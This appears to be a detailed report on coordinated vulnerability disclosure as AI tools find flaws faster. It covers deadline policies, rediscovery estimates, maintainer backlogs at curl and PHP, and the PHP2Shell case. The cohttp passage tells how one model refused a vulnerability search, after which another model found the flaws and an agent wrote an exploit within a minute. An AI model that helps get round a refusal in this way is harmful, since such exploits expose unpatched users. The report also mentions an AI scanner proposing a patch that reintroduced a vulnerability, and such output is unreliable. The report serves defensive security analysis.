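OpenSSF's date falls on 1 June because day 90 is a Sunday and the following Monday is a US public holiday. OpenAI's policy gives no date for any row. OpenAI would normally wait for the maintainer's permission to publish, but could publish earlier or not at all.

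Under its new terms, Anthropic withholds the full details of a flaw for longer if the maintainer patches it early. It would publish the details of a flaw patched on 11 March on 10 April, ten days later than if the flaw had gone unpatched. If the maintainer rates the flaw medium and Anthropic agrees, the deadline moves to 15 April. That is one day later than the extension would allow, and the maintainer doesn't have to show any progress to get it.

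Project Zero discloses a flaw on the same date regardless of when the patch ships. If that date is 30 April, users have 50 days to install a patch that ships on 11 March, but only two days if it ships on 28 April. A vendor that wants its customers to have time to update before disclosure has to release the patch well before the deadline.

### Fixed dates or case-by-case decisions

A fixed publication date lets maintainers plan their work and prevents slow vendors from delaying publication by promising a fix later. Project Zero says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose those examples and didn't name the vendors, but the examples fit its wider record, in which vendors fixed most flaws on time.

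A fixed deadline also lets outsiders check whether a fix is late. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of each report, who received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explained that the notice, which contains no technical details, was mainly for companies that build the affected component into their own products, because they have to pass the patch on to users and may not know that one is coming. Big Sleep joined the trial. On 3 November 2026 the public list showed 44 open reports and six that had passed their deadline unfixed. Silvanovich's announcement left open whether the list would continue.

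Strict deadlines also mean that some flaws become public before vendors patch them. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 during a 14-day grace period, so only 60 became public without a patch. Project Zero has now removed the grace period. Without it, 298 flaws would have become public unpatched over the same period if vendors had worked at the same speed.

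The shorter deadlines will be harder for vendors to meet. By 3 November, vendors had closed 57 of the reports that Project Zero sent them in 2026. Of these, 21 had taken more than 60 days and 38 more than 30. Some of those vendors could probably have worked faster, since they had 90 days, but the count leaves out slow cases that were still open. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps partly because some vendors said they might stop trying if they couldn't meet it.

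Discretion over timing suits cases in which any preset deadline would be wrong. Even a 90-day deadline would have expired before the joint release of the patches for Kaminsky's DNS flaw. A volunteer maintainer who is ill or has no time may also need a flexible deadline. OpenAI's October 2026 plan for critical flaws gives maintainers a say by letting them decide who learns of the flaws first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*.

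OpenAI's policy allows it to leave a flaw unpublished for a year. It could also allow publication after a week, since OpenAI may act to protect its own property or when it thinks a maintainer is unlikely to respond properly. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the timing alone whether OpenAI has broken its policy. By default, OpenAI waits for permission to publish, which resembles letting vendors set the date, a practice Project Zero's researchers gave up because fixes came too slowly. OpenAI now supplies patches and engineers as well as reports, which may reduce the delay, but it has published no repair times that would show this.

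A fixed deadline with rare, public exceptions seems the better default, because it allows for hard cases without making every deadline negotiable. Project Zero had granted 10 extensions in 2,103 cases by July 2025 and published the list. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days. But even Project Zero has found it hard to keep its shortest deadline, which is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Four of the ten extensions involved such flaws, and three of those flaws stayed private for about 100 days.

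All four policies let the organizations depart from the stated terms. OpenSSF may move a date "based on extreme circumstances", such as an earthquake in the maintainers' country, and Google uses the same phrase. Silvanovich expects to keep making rare exceptions like the one for Spectre. Anthropic's wording is looser. It "may deviate from this default timeline for various reasons", and most of its promises begin with "aim" or "generally". OpenAI reserves the right to "change or deviate from this policy" and says that nobody may rely on it.

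OpenSSF promises to tell the maintainer whenever it changes a disclosure date. Anthropic will explain a change "as appropriate", which doesn't oblige it to tell the public. An outsider who sees an Anthropic deadline pass without publication may therefore not know whether the deadline was extended or missed.

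## How long should a flaw stay secret when AI can find it again?

Anthropic and Project Zero are both moving to 30-day deadlines for serious flaws. A longer window gives the maintainer more time to write and test a patch, but users stay exposed in the meantime to anyone who finds the flaw independently. CERT/CC's *disclosure timing* points out that attackers don't care when a vendor plans to release its patch. Other finders are also free to publish, because an embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. The right length therefore depends on how soon someone else will probably find the flaw and how many maintainers can patch it before then.

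### A model of rediscovery

Suppose other parties find the same flaw at a constant average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it within T days is

1 − e^(−λT)

where e is the constant 2.718. The rates in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Average rate | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rediscovery a year | 8% | 12% | 15% | 22% |
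| One every 60 days | 39% | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| One a week | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a flaw is rediscovered once a year on average, cutting the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery before disclosure from 22% to 8%. At one rediscovery every 60 days, the cut halves the chance. At one a week, it makes almost no difference, because someone else will find nearly every flaw within a month.

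A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers patch sooner. If they miss it, the finder publishes a flaw that has no fix. Suppose maintainers now patch 100 flaws on day 90, and under a 30-day deadline they would patch 80 on day 30 and the other 20 still on day 90. If outsiders rediscover each flaw once a year on average, they learn of 22 flaws before a patch comes out under the current timing. Under the 30-day deadline, they learn of about 6 through rediscovery and 20 through publication, or 26 in all, so the shorter deadline does harm. If they rediscover each flaw every 60 days on average, the total drops from 78 to about 51, so the shorter deadline helps.

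By the same formula, if maintainers patch a share p of the flaws on time, outsiders learn early of a share 1 − p·e^(−30λ), compared with 1 − e^(−90λ) under the old deadline. The shorter window does better when p is greater than e^(−60λ), which is 85% at one rediscovery a year and 37% at one every 60 days.

Of Project Zero's 2026 reports that vendors had closed by early November, only a third were closed within 30 days. That share is slightly below even the lower break-even point, so a 30-day deadline would probably do harm if vendors didn't speed up.

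The example treats rediscovery by one honest researcher as no better than publication to every attacker, which makes the shorter window look better than it is. It also leaves out a benefit of publishing an unpatched flaw, which is that users can switch off the affected feature. The rediscovery rate surely varies between projects too, since many groups scan the Linux kernel but perhaps nobody else is looking at a small library.

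### Evidence on rediscovery

Two well-known estimates of how often others find a secret flaw date from 2017, before language models could do such work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a private stockpile of flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public bug records and put the figure at 15% to 20%.

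If the rate of rediscovery is constant, those estimates imply a chance of about 1% to 5% that someone else will find a flaw within 90 days. But Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days and only slightly more within 120, so second finds may cluster soon after the first. Even at the Android rate, a 30-day deadline would have done harm unless maintainers patched the great majority of flaws on time.

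In April 2026, maintainers began to debate on the oss-security mailing list whether AI had changed this. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, opened the discussion with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find what an AI tool had found. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before embargoes ended. Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, wrote that duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

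None of these accounts includes a count, so they can't supply a value for λ. They leave out attackers, who don't report what they find. They also concern some of the most closely examined software, where duplicates should be most common.

ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, objected in the same discussion that people were exaggerating the number of duplicates. Stanley had not called any of its reports a duplicate. Twelve reports are too few to show whether the number was exaggerated, because even if 22% of such reports were duplicates, about one set of twelve in twenty would contain none.

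People in the debate also disagreed about how easy rediscovery is. Stanley relayed colleagues' objection that AI services are slow and expensive, so "anyone can find it" means only anyone with enough time and money. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, thinks determination matters more than the strength of the model, since an attacker can run a small model repeatedly. This is plausible for a valuable target, but an attacker has less reason to pay for repeated searches of obscure software.

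Stanley also worried that maintainers might leak flaws by asking AI services to help write patches. If a service trains its next model on those conversations, later users might find the flaw more easily. Colleagues answered that new data takes about six months to reach a model, twice as long as OpenStack's maximum embargo of 90 days, and that some business contracts forbid such training. Stanley doubted that the delay was the same everywhere or would stay that long.

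Anthropic says rediscovery is rising but gives no figures. It could probably estimate a rate, because maintainers' replies show which of its thousands of reports described flaws they already knew about. Its test of 97 serious findings in October included 11 duplicates, but that number mixes flaws that others had found with repeats of Anthropic's own findings. The test also did not measure the time between finds.

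A flaw can also come to light again long after it was first reported. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a 2024 security audit had already found one of the PHP flaws patched in October 2026. The project had not fixed it when a review by AI companies drew attention to it again.

### How a patch reveals a flaw

A flaw is much harder to keep secret once its patch is public. Suppose a web server should only give visitors files from one folder. It rejects addresses with two dots, which would let a visitor reach files outside that folder, but it doesn't account for browsers that write a dot as the code "%2e". Programmers call this kind of flaw path traversal. If a patch makes the server decode the address before checking it, an attacker can learn from the patch exactly what to type into a server that hasn't been updated. Reading the change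 used to take skill and patience, but a model can now do it in moments.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Someone found the flaw using Anthropic's Claude Fable, and the trading firm Jane Street passed on the report privately. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the library, proposed a fix in public so that more people could review it. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own web server was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack. Normally, the review would last several days and the release would follow within two weeks.

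The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone runs programs that watch public code for security fixes. Automated scanners try path traversal on web servers all the time, and this was one server on one day.

Madhavapeddy's other test is stronger evidence. Before examining the fix in detail, he asked AI models to look for this general kind of flaw in the affected code. Claude Fable refused for security reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems, and his agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

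Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concluded that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an AI agent to find it, which is slightly too strong because Madhavapeddy knew which code to search as well as what to look for. But those details can easily leak during an embargo, for example through a maintainer's question on a mailing list or an odd change in an unused part of the project. Madhavapeddy also cites an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions and 7% when it didn't. Models have improved a great deal since, so they probably need less of a hint.

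*Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), a post by the security firm Calif, describes a flaw in the web server nginx that the firm found with Claude and reported on 10 March. The fix came out on 24 March, and a public project called Vulnerability Spoiler Alert identified it as a security fix the same day.

Some maintainers try to hide what a patch is for. Tarreau removes unnecessary details from the description of a change, merges it and releases a new version quickly. Demi Marie Obenour (2026) quotes Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, who objects that distributors miss important fixes when nobody tells them which changes affect security. Obenour adds that installing each new release is no longer enough, because waiting for the release now takes too long. A vague description may therefore delay defenders more than attackers, who can have a model read every change.

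Project Zero no longer delays publication after a patch, because attackers can quickly work out the flaw from the patch itself. Silvanovich adds that the delay could give users a false sense of safety. Operators still need time to install the patch, but the finder can't give them that time by withholding details of the flaw.

### How quickly attacks follow

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers attacks from January to August. Over those eight months, the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in that period, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

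Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the monthly averages.

| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 7 |

The last row shows roughly how many flaws attackers began to exploit only after the vendor knew about them. That number nearly tripled, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare old and new versions of a program than to look for zero-days, but they did not observe this directly.

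An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of publication and five more groups within a week. Madhavapeddy cites faster cases. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in the programming tool marimo nine hours after the advisory, though nobody had published an exploit. For a flaw in the AI tool Langflow, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

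Madhavapeddy also cites a Google estimate that attacks now begin on average seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018–19. A few attacks that began months before the patch can shift this average a long way, so it doesn't show that attackers usually act first. The average also covers only exploited flaws, which are rare. Google counted 141, or about one for every 500 of the more than 67,000 CVE records published by late September, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

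A shorter disclosure window can reduce attacks on unpatched flaws, but it doesn't give operators more time to install a patch once it is out. Google's totals also don't show how often attackers exploited a flaw that someone had already reported privately, and those are the attacks a shorter window could most directly prevent.

### Projects that publish reports at once

Some maintainers would drop the embargo for many flaws. In October 2026 curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public bug tracker. Josh Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports the change. A maintainer working under an embargo can't use the project's public code or automated tests, can't ask the community for a review, and has to keep track of who knows about which flaw. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because someone forgets one of these precautions.

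Stanley gives similar reasons. OpenStack's coordinators had so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident, and a public report lets more people help with the fix. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers who seemed to agree. In the model's terms, they expect others to rediscover a flaw so soon that secrecy gains little, and they expect openness to speed up the patch.

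The argument is strongest for minor flaws, since they are less useful to an attacker and handling them privately takes nearly as much work as for serious ones. But the reporter has to judge a flaw's severity before choosing where to report it, and if they mistake a serious flaw for a minor one, it becomes public immediately. Bressers accepts that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers, and calls the expected benefits of public reporting speculation based on experience.

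Publishing flaws immediately can also discourage people from reporting them. ROI AI was disappointed when OpenStack made one of its serious reports public, and said it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. Tim Shephard (2026), also of ROI AI, still argued for fixing flaws faster to shorten exposure, because AI lets many more people find old weaknesses in large projects and combine them.

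### Arguments for more time

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox (2026) argues for Red Hat that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, despite AI's speed. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), an article with the same title in Spanish, explains that experts have to confirm the flaw, assess its real effect, develop a reliable fix and advise operators, who then need time to protect their users. Red Hat also warns that publishing a flaw before a patch exists leaves users defenceless.

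These are good reasons to avoid publishing unpatched flaws, but they don't justify a particular number of days. Extra time protects users only while the flaw stays private, and Lang, a Red Hat engineer, reported that independent groups were finding the same flaws during embargoes.

Trust can also break down when one participant publishes before the agreed time. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a case from November. The security company Semgrep, where Space Rogue works, had received advance notice of a serious flaw and prepared protections for its customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. The case shows that defenders can do a lot with even a day's notice, but that one participant can easily cut that time short.

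Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline could also lead them to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones reported by others. This problem should shrink if most finders adopt similar deadlines, but vendors would then have to fix everything faster.

Some repairs take longer than a month. The security company Wiz reported the PHP flaws on 24 August, and the PHP project acknowledged the reports on 21 September, according to the timeline that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. A 30-day deadline would have expired two days later. The patches came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report. A shorter deadline might have brought an earlier reply, but it might also have made the flaws public before a patch was ready.

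Anthropic answers such objections in general terms. It says that it allows separate timelines for the slowest repairs and sends guidance and suggested patches with its reports. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. This help may let maintainers write patches faster, but it does little for the operators who have to install them. Anthropic hasn't said what share of maintainers it expects to meet the new deadline.

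The evidence supports a window shorter than 90 days for serious flaws in heavily scanned software, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right length. Project Zero's gradual reduction seems safer than Anthropic's single cut, because Project Zero can see how many vendors meet a 60-day deadline before it moves to 30. Anthropic is making the whole change about six weeks after announcing it, and many of its reports go to volunteers.

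Some maintainers have had more than 90 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws whose deadlines had passed. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports.

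## Can maintainers and users apply fixes as fast as flaws are found?

Maintainers other than those getting an extra 30 days from Anthropic also have backlogs. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. That was still the newest count at the end of the month, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated the same figures.

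### Patch rates since May

Anthropic published its first count on 22 May. The table compares it with the Anthropic count of 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% | |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

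The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch nearly tripled. Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three.

These figures somewhat understate how many flaws have been fixed. In May, Anthropic pointed out that most of its reports were still well within the 90-day window. Some maintainers also fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to have Claude search for those fixes, and it may miss some. The share fixed can never reach 100% either, because the total includes unreviewed reports that may be wrong and real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix.

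By November, though, the age of the reports no longer explained the low share of flaws patched. All 1,596 flaws in the May total had been reported to maintainers at least 164 days earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 61% of them would still have had no known patch. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the May figure was probably too high. But even if a quarter of the May reports were duplicates, nearly half of the rest would still have had no known patch. Unanswered emails don't explain the low share either. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports by November, so at least 3,006 flaws had a reply but no known patch.

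In May Anthropic also said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If Anthropic had reported these flaws evenly over 60 days and each had taken exactly two weeks to patch, maintainers would have patched everything reported in the first 46 days, or about 77%. They had patched 75 of 530, or 14%. The average probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which leaves out the slow cases because only quick repairs have had time to finish early in a programme.

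The same figures suggest that maintainers deal with serious flaws first. If 75 of the 97 patches were for serious flaws, the remaining 22 fixed only 2% of the other 1,066 flaws. Maintainers may have fixed some minor bugs among those 1,066 without telling anyone.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a harsher view. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 entries to its public ledger of findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. The comparison is unfair to maintainers, who had never received most of those findings. The ledger is also a poor measure of repairs, since it showed 217 fixes when Anthropic's own dashboard counted 629. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of those flaws. The delays therefore don't seem to have led to many attacks so far, though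 some may have gone unnoticed.

### How the queue grows

A suspected flaw waits for Anthropic to check and send it, then for the maintainer to patch it, and then for operators to install the patch. At each stage, the queue grows whenever work arrives faster than people finish it. A new item's wait in days is roughly the number of items ahead of it divided by the number finished per day.

Garrity estimated the first wait from the May figures. Anthropic had taken about 60 days to send 1,596 reports, so at the same pace all 23,019 candidates would take

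23,019 ÷ (1,596 ÷ 60) ≈ 865 days, or 2.4 years

The calculation assumes that Anthropic keeps sending reports at the same rate, that its models find nothing new in the meantime, and that every candidate is worth reporting. Garrity acknowledges that many candidates may not be real flaws. The 2.4-year figure also counts reports that Anthropic had already sent. Without them, the wait would be 2.2 years. Both figures cover only the time until the last maintainer hears of a flaw.

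From May to November the number of candidate flaws the models had found grew by about 91 a day, more than four times as fast as the number of reports. By November Anthropic had 32,879 unreported candidates, although its reviewers had already rejected some of them. At 21 reports a day, sending them all would take more than four years. Maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws already reported if they kept to three a day and received no new ones. Both queues were getting longer, though these estimates are not forecasts because a few large projects could change the pace.

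Sending reports faster would reduce Anthropic's backlog by adding to the maintainers'. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports, and its OSS Scanner leaves maintainers to check the reports as well as fix the flaws.

Releasing fixes can also create more work for maintainers. As soon as curl announces a set of fixes, people feed them to AI models and look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The number of new reports may fall once the models have found most of the old flaws. Some people expect a plateau within a few years, as happened with fuzzing, a method that feeds a program random input until it crashes. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, is less sure, because the tools keep improving and programmers add new flaws as they change the code.

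### What the reports cost maintainers

In September 2025 the curl project received three or four security reports a week. A team of seven handled them and sent a first reply within an hour on average (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Many reports at that time were worthless text from AI tools. They became so frequent that on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

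The worthless reports had largely disappeared by March, but better ones arrived in greater numbers. About 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and more than 20 others said they did. The poll was informal, so it can't show how common the trend is.

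By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Someone has to verify each report and judge its importance. If the flaw is real, they also have to write a patch, identify the affected versions and write the advisory. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that this took up nearly all his working days and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. He could have ignored the reports, but he felt responsible for software that runs on billions of devices.

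The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August to give its members a break, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). By 9 October the team had a record 24 confirmed flaws waiting for the next release (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*). Later that month it received about ten new reports a day for a week.

This pressure led curl to move low- and medium-severity reports into public view. Stenberg expects the change to spread the work among more people rather than reduce it, and accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to use a minor flaw. The team also considered dismissing low-severity flaws entirely, but the CVE programme's rules allow a finder to appeal, and another body can then issue the record that curl refused.

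The 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner arrived ten days after the change. Stenberg published the team's verdicts on 18 November.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 described real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Another 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is because curl has become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg rated the reports as high quality but said problems were labelled as vulnerabilities far too readily, and that curl might leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

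The team that handles security reports for PHP has a similar workload. Daubois (2026), a member of the team, writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that from 1 July to mid-October 2026 it published 15 CVE records and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or didn't describe a vulnerability. If each CVE record came from one report, about one in eight finished reports was valid. Daubois says that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. Most of the checking therefore went into reports that produced no advisory, although some led to improvements in PHP. The team still had a backlog in October, a week before it released the fixes for the critical flaws reported in August.

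Maintainers also depend on organisations that have queues of their own. Saini reports in *Security and Vendor response*, a paper for the open-source industry body OpenUK, that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026 and made more than 6,000 decisions about advisories a month that spring, but was still receiving more than it could review. PHP avoids this queue because it is allowed to assign its own CVE numbers, which most small projects can't do. Operators have also had less help deciding which of the new fixes to install first since NIST stopped trying to analyse every record for the National Vulnerability Database.

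### Money, models and pacing

Paying more people to do the work is the most direct remedy. Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, funds a security team at the PHP Foundation. In September the PHP Foundation used part of that grant to add Daniel Scherzer to the team temporarily (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Scherzer works on reports of problems that don't amount to vulnerabilities. Fixing them still makes PHP sturdier and prevents later reports about the same weak spots.

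Scherzer was already a release manager for PHP and knew the code. Few people know any given project that well, and money can't quickly produce more. Stenberg likewise said in May that it was a little late for short-term help because the curl team was already fully occupied. For the longer term, he wants companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts, which already pay for some developers to work on it full time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic has also set up a $35 million open-source fund.

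Free access to AI models can speed up the checking. OpenAI has given PHP's security team access to Daybreak Red, the most powerful tier of its defence programme. The team uses it to follow a reported attack through the code, test whether the claimed harm is possible, and group reports that have the same underlying cause. PHP also had access to Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Daubois stresses that a person still decides every case after trying to reproduce the problem. These tools probably saved PHP a lot of time, but the backlog remained.

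Companies that fix their own code seem to move much faster. Business customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to owning the code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Both figures count fixes but not the flaws found, so they can't be compared directly with the 12% for open-source projects. Still, the difference is so large that staff and control over the code probably matter at least as much as the model.

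Agreeing on a pace with maintainers protects small teams from receiving hundreds of reports at once, and Anthropic says it will keep agreeing on one under its shorter deadlines. But Anthropic can only slow its own reports, and curl also gets reports from many other people with capable models. A flaw that Anthropic holds back stays unpatched, just as it would in the maintainer's queue, but a maintainer who had the reports could pick out the urgent ones. Pacing therefore makes most sense for minor flaws, and Anthropic could safely send the worst ones straight away.

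### Patches written by AI

Maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down in May said they needed more time to design patches. Good suggested patches should help with that. The best public evidence on the quality of such patches comes from curl's scanner reports. Stenberg found some almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through an overlong report and then write the fix. Two weeks after the batch arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open.

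In one case, the scanner wrongly flagged a piece of curl's code that was already correct, and recommended replacing it with a version that contained the vulnerability the report warned about. This was only one case in 45, but maintainers have to review every patch carefully if any of them might introduce a flaw.

AI tools also write code changes for people who may not understand them. In October curl's maintainers noticed a steep rise in such contributions, many of which came with long machine-written explanations in place of a conversation. Each contributor can now have only two proposed changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). In this case AI made it easier to propose changes and left the maintainers with more to review.

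Results look better when specialists check the patches before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's Patch the Planet produced its first dozens of merged fixes in a five-day sprint, and Google DeepMind's CodeMender has contributed dozens more. Those counts leave out patches that reviewers rejected or rewrote, so they don't show how good the models' first drafts were. Similarly, Saini points out that none of the companies that sell early fixes to their customers publishes the share of findings that end in a fix merged into the original project.

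A patch can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose a program lacks the same length check in three places and the model adds it in only one. The reported crash stops, so the patch passes its test, but the other two places remain vulnerable and attackers can learn from the published fix what to look for. Researchers with AI tools already search curl's new fixes for omissions of this kind, so a hurried patch may lead to more reports.

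### From a released patch to an installed one

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it widely. Its count of 629 patched flaws therefore does not measure how many systems are safe. A month after the well-publicised DNS patches of 2008, many servers still lacked them. Stenberg expects installing today's fixes to take even longer than writing them.

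Operators such as hospitals and banks have reasons to wait before installing a patch. It can break something, so they test it first, and installing it may require shutting down a service. AI is increasing the number of patches they have to test. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its number to keep growing. Anthropic advises operators to shorten their testing, but this makes a faulty update more likely to get through. It also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

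Many of the new flaws don't justify this effort. Stenberg complains that AI models find flaws in strange combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. If one of these flaws gets a CVE record, organisations around the world have to respond to it. That work makes no user safer, and it leaves the people who do it less time for flaws that attackers could use.

Users usually get a fix by installing the newest version, but a large organisation may have built its systems around an old version or modified the code. Someone then has to backport the fix, which means rewriting it for the old version. For its October release, the curl project backported all the pending fixes to three older versions that it still supports and published everything on the same day (Stenberg). Users of any other old version had to upgrade or backport the fixes themselves.

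Some companies now sell backports, which are fixes adapted to older versions of software. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell, which backports fixes to the versions its subscribers already run. Saini reports that Red Hat also offers the fixes it develops to the original projects. A small organisation that runs the same old versions without a subscription may have to wait for the original project to accept a fix, and then still has to adapt it to its own version.

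Fixes take longest to reach embedded devices. There are perhaps 30 billion copies of curl, many of them inside cars, televisions, printers and kitchen equipment (Stenberg). The curl team can't update these devices. The manufacturer has to take the new version, test it with the device's other software and issue an update, which the owner may then have to install. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports the model, the flaw stays for as long as someone uses the device. The owner could disconnect it from the internet, but most owners don't know their devices contain curl.

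## What happened when the PHP flaws had to be kept secret by many parties?

PHP runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates, but the PHP project publishes only source code. Operators usually install a version built by a Linux distributor or hosting company, so fixes reach servers through many organisations. In 2026, nearly 100 vendors had to keep two critical PHP flaws secret while they prepared for the same release, and the flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned date.

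The flaws, called PHP2Shell, let an attacker without a login run commands on some servers that use PHP. One is in how PHP manages memory and the other is in how it handles errors. Nearly every request to a PHP website passes through both parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Researchers could exploit the memory flaw on one common type of server with the default settings. Other attacks depended on which application the server was running.

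### The fix that stalled in 2024

In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw. The team could imagine a theoretical attack, but nobody found a practical one, and the team gave priority to problems with clearer effects.

The security team drafted several fixes, each with a drawback. One would have broken existing programs, and another would have given attackers a new way to overload a server. A third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The team decided by consensus, and the few developers who knew this part of PHP well had many other duties. Work on the fix stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the security team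 is moving towards majority decisions.

Because PHP's own developer had found this flaw, no disclosure deadline applied and nobody outside could press the team to accept an imperfect repair.

### Ten weeks of secrecy

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting with Volker Dusch, who works on AI security at the PHP Foundation, and showed the team a small working exploit. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that everyone who saw it agreed the flaw was real. According to OpenAI, Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

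Calif sent its report on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September. From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation. Several developers worked on it full time, eventually through nights and weekends. The same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and Dusch said that missing one would be a problem because it would mean another release.

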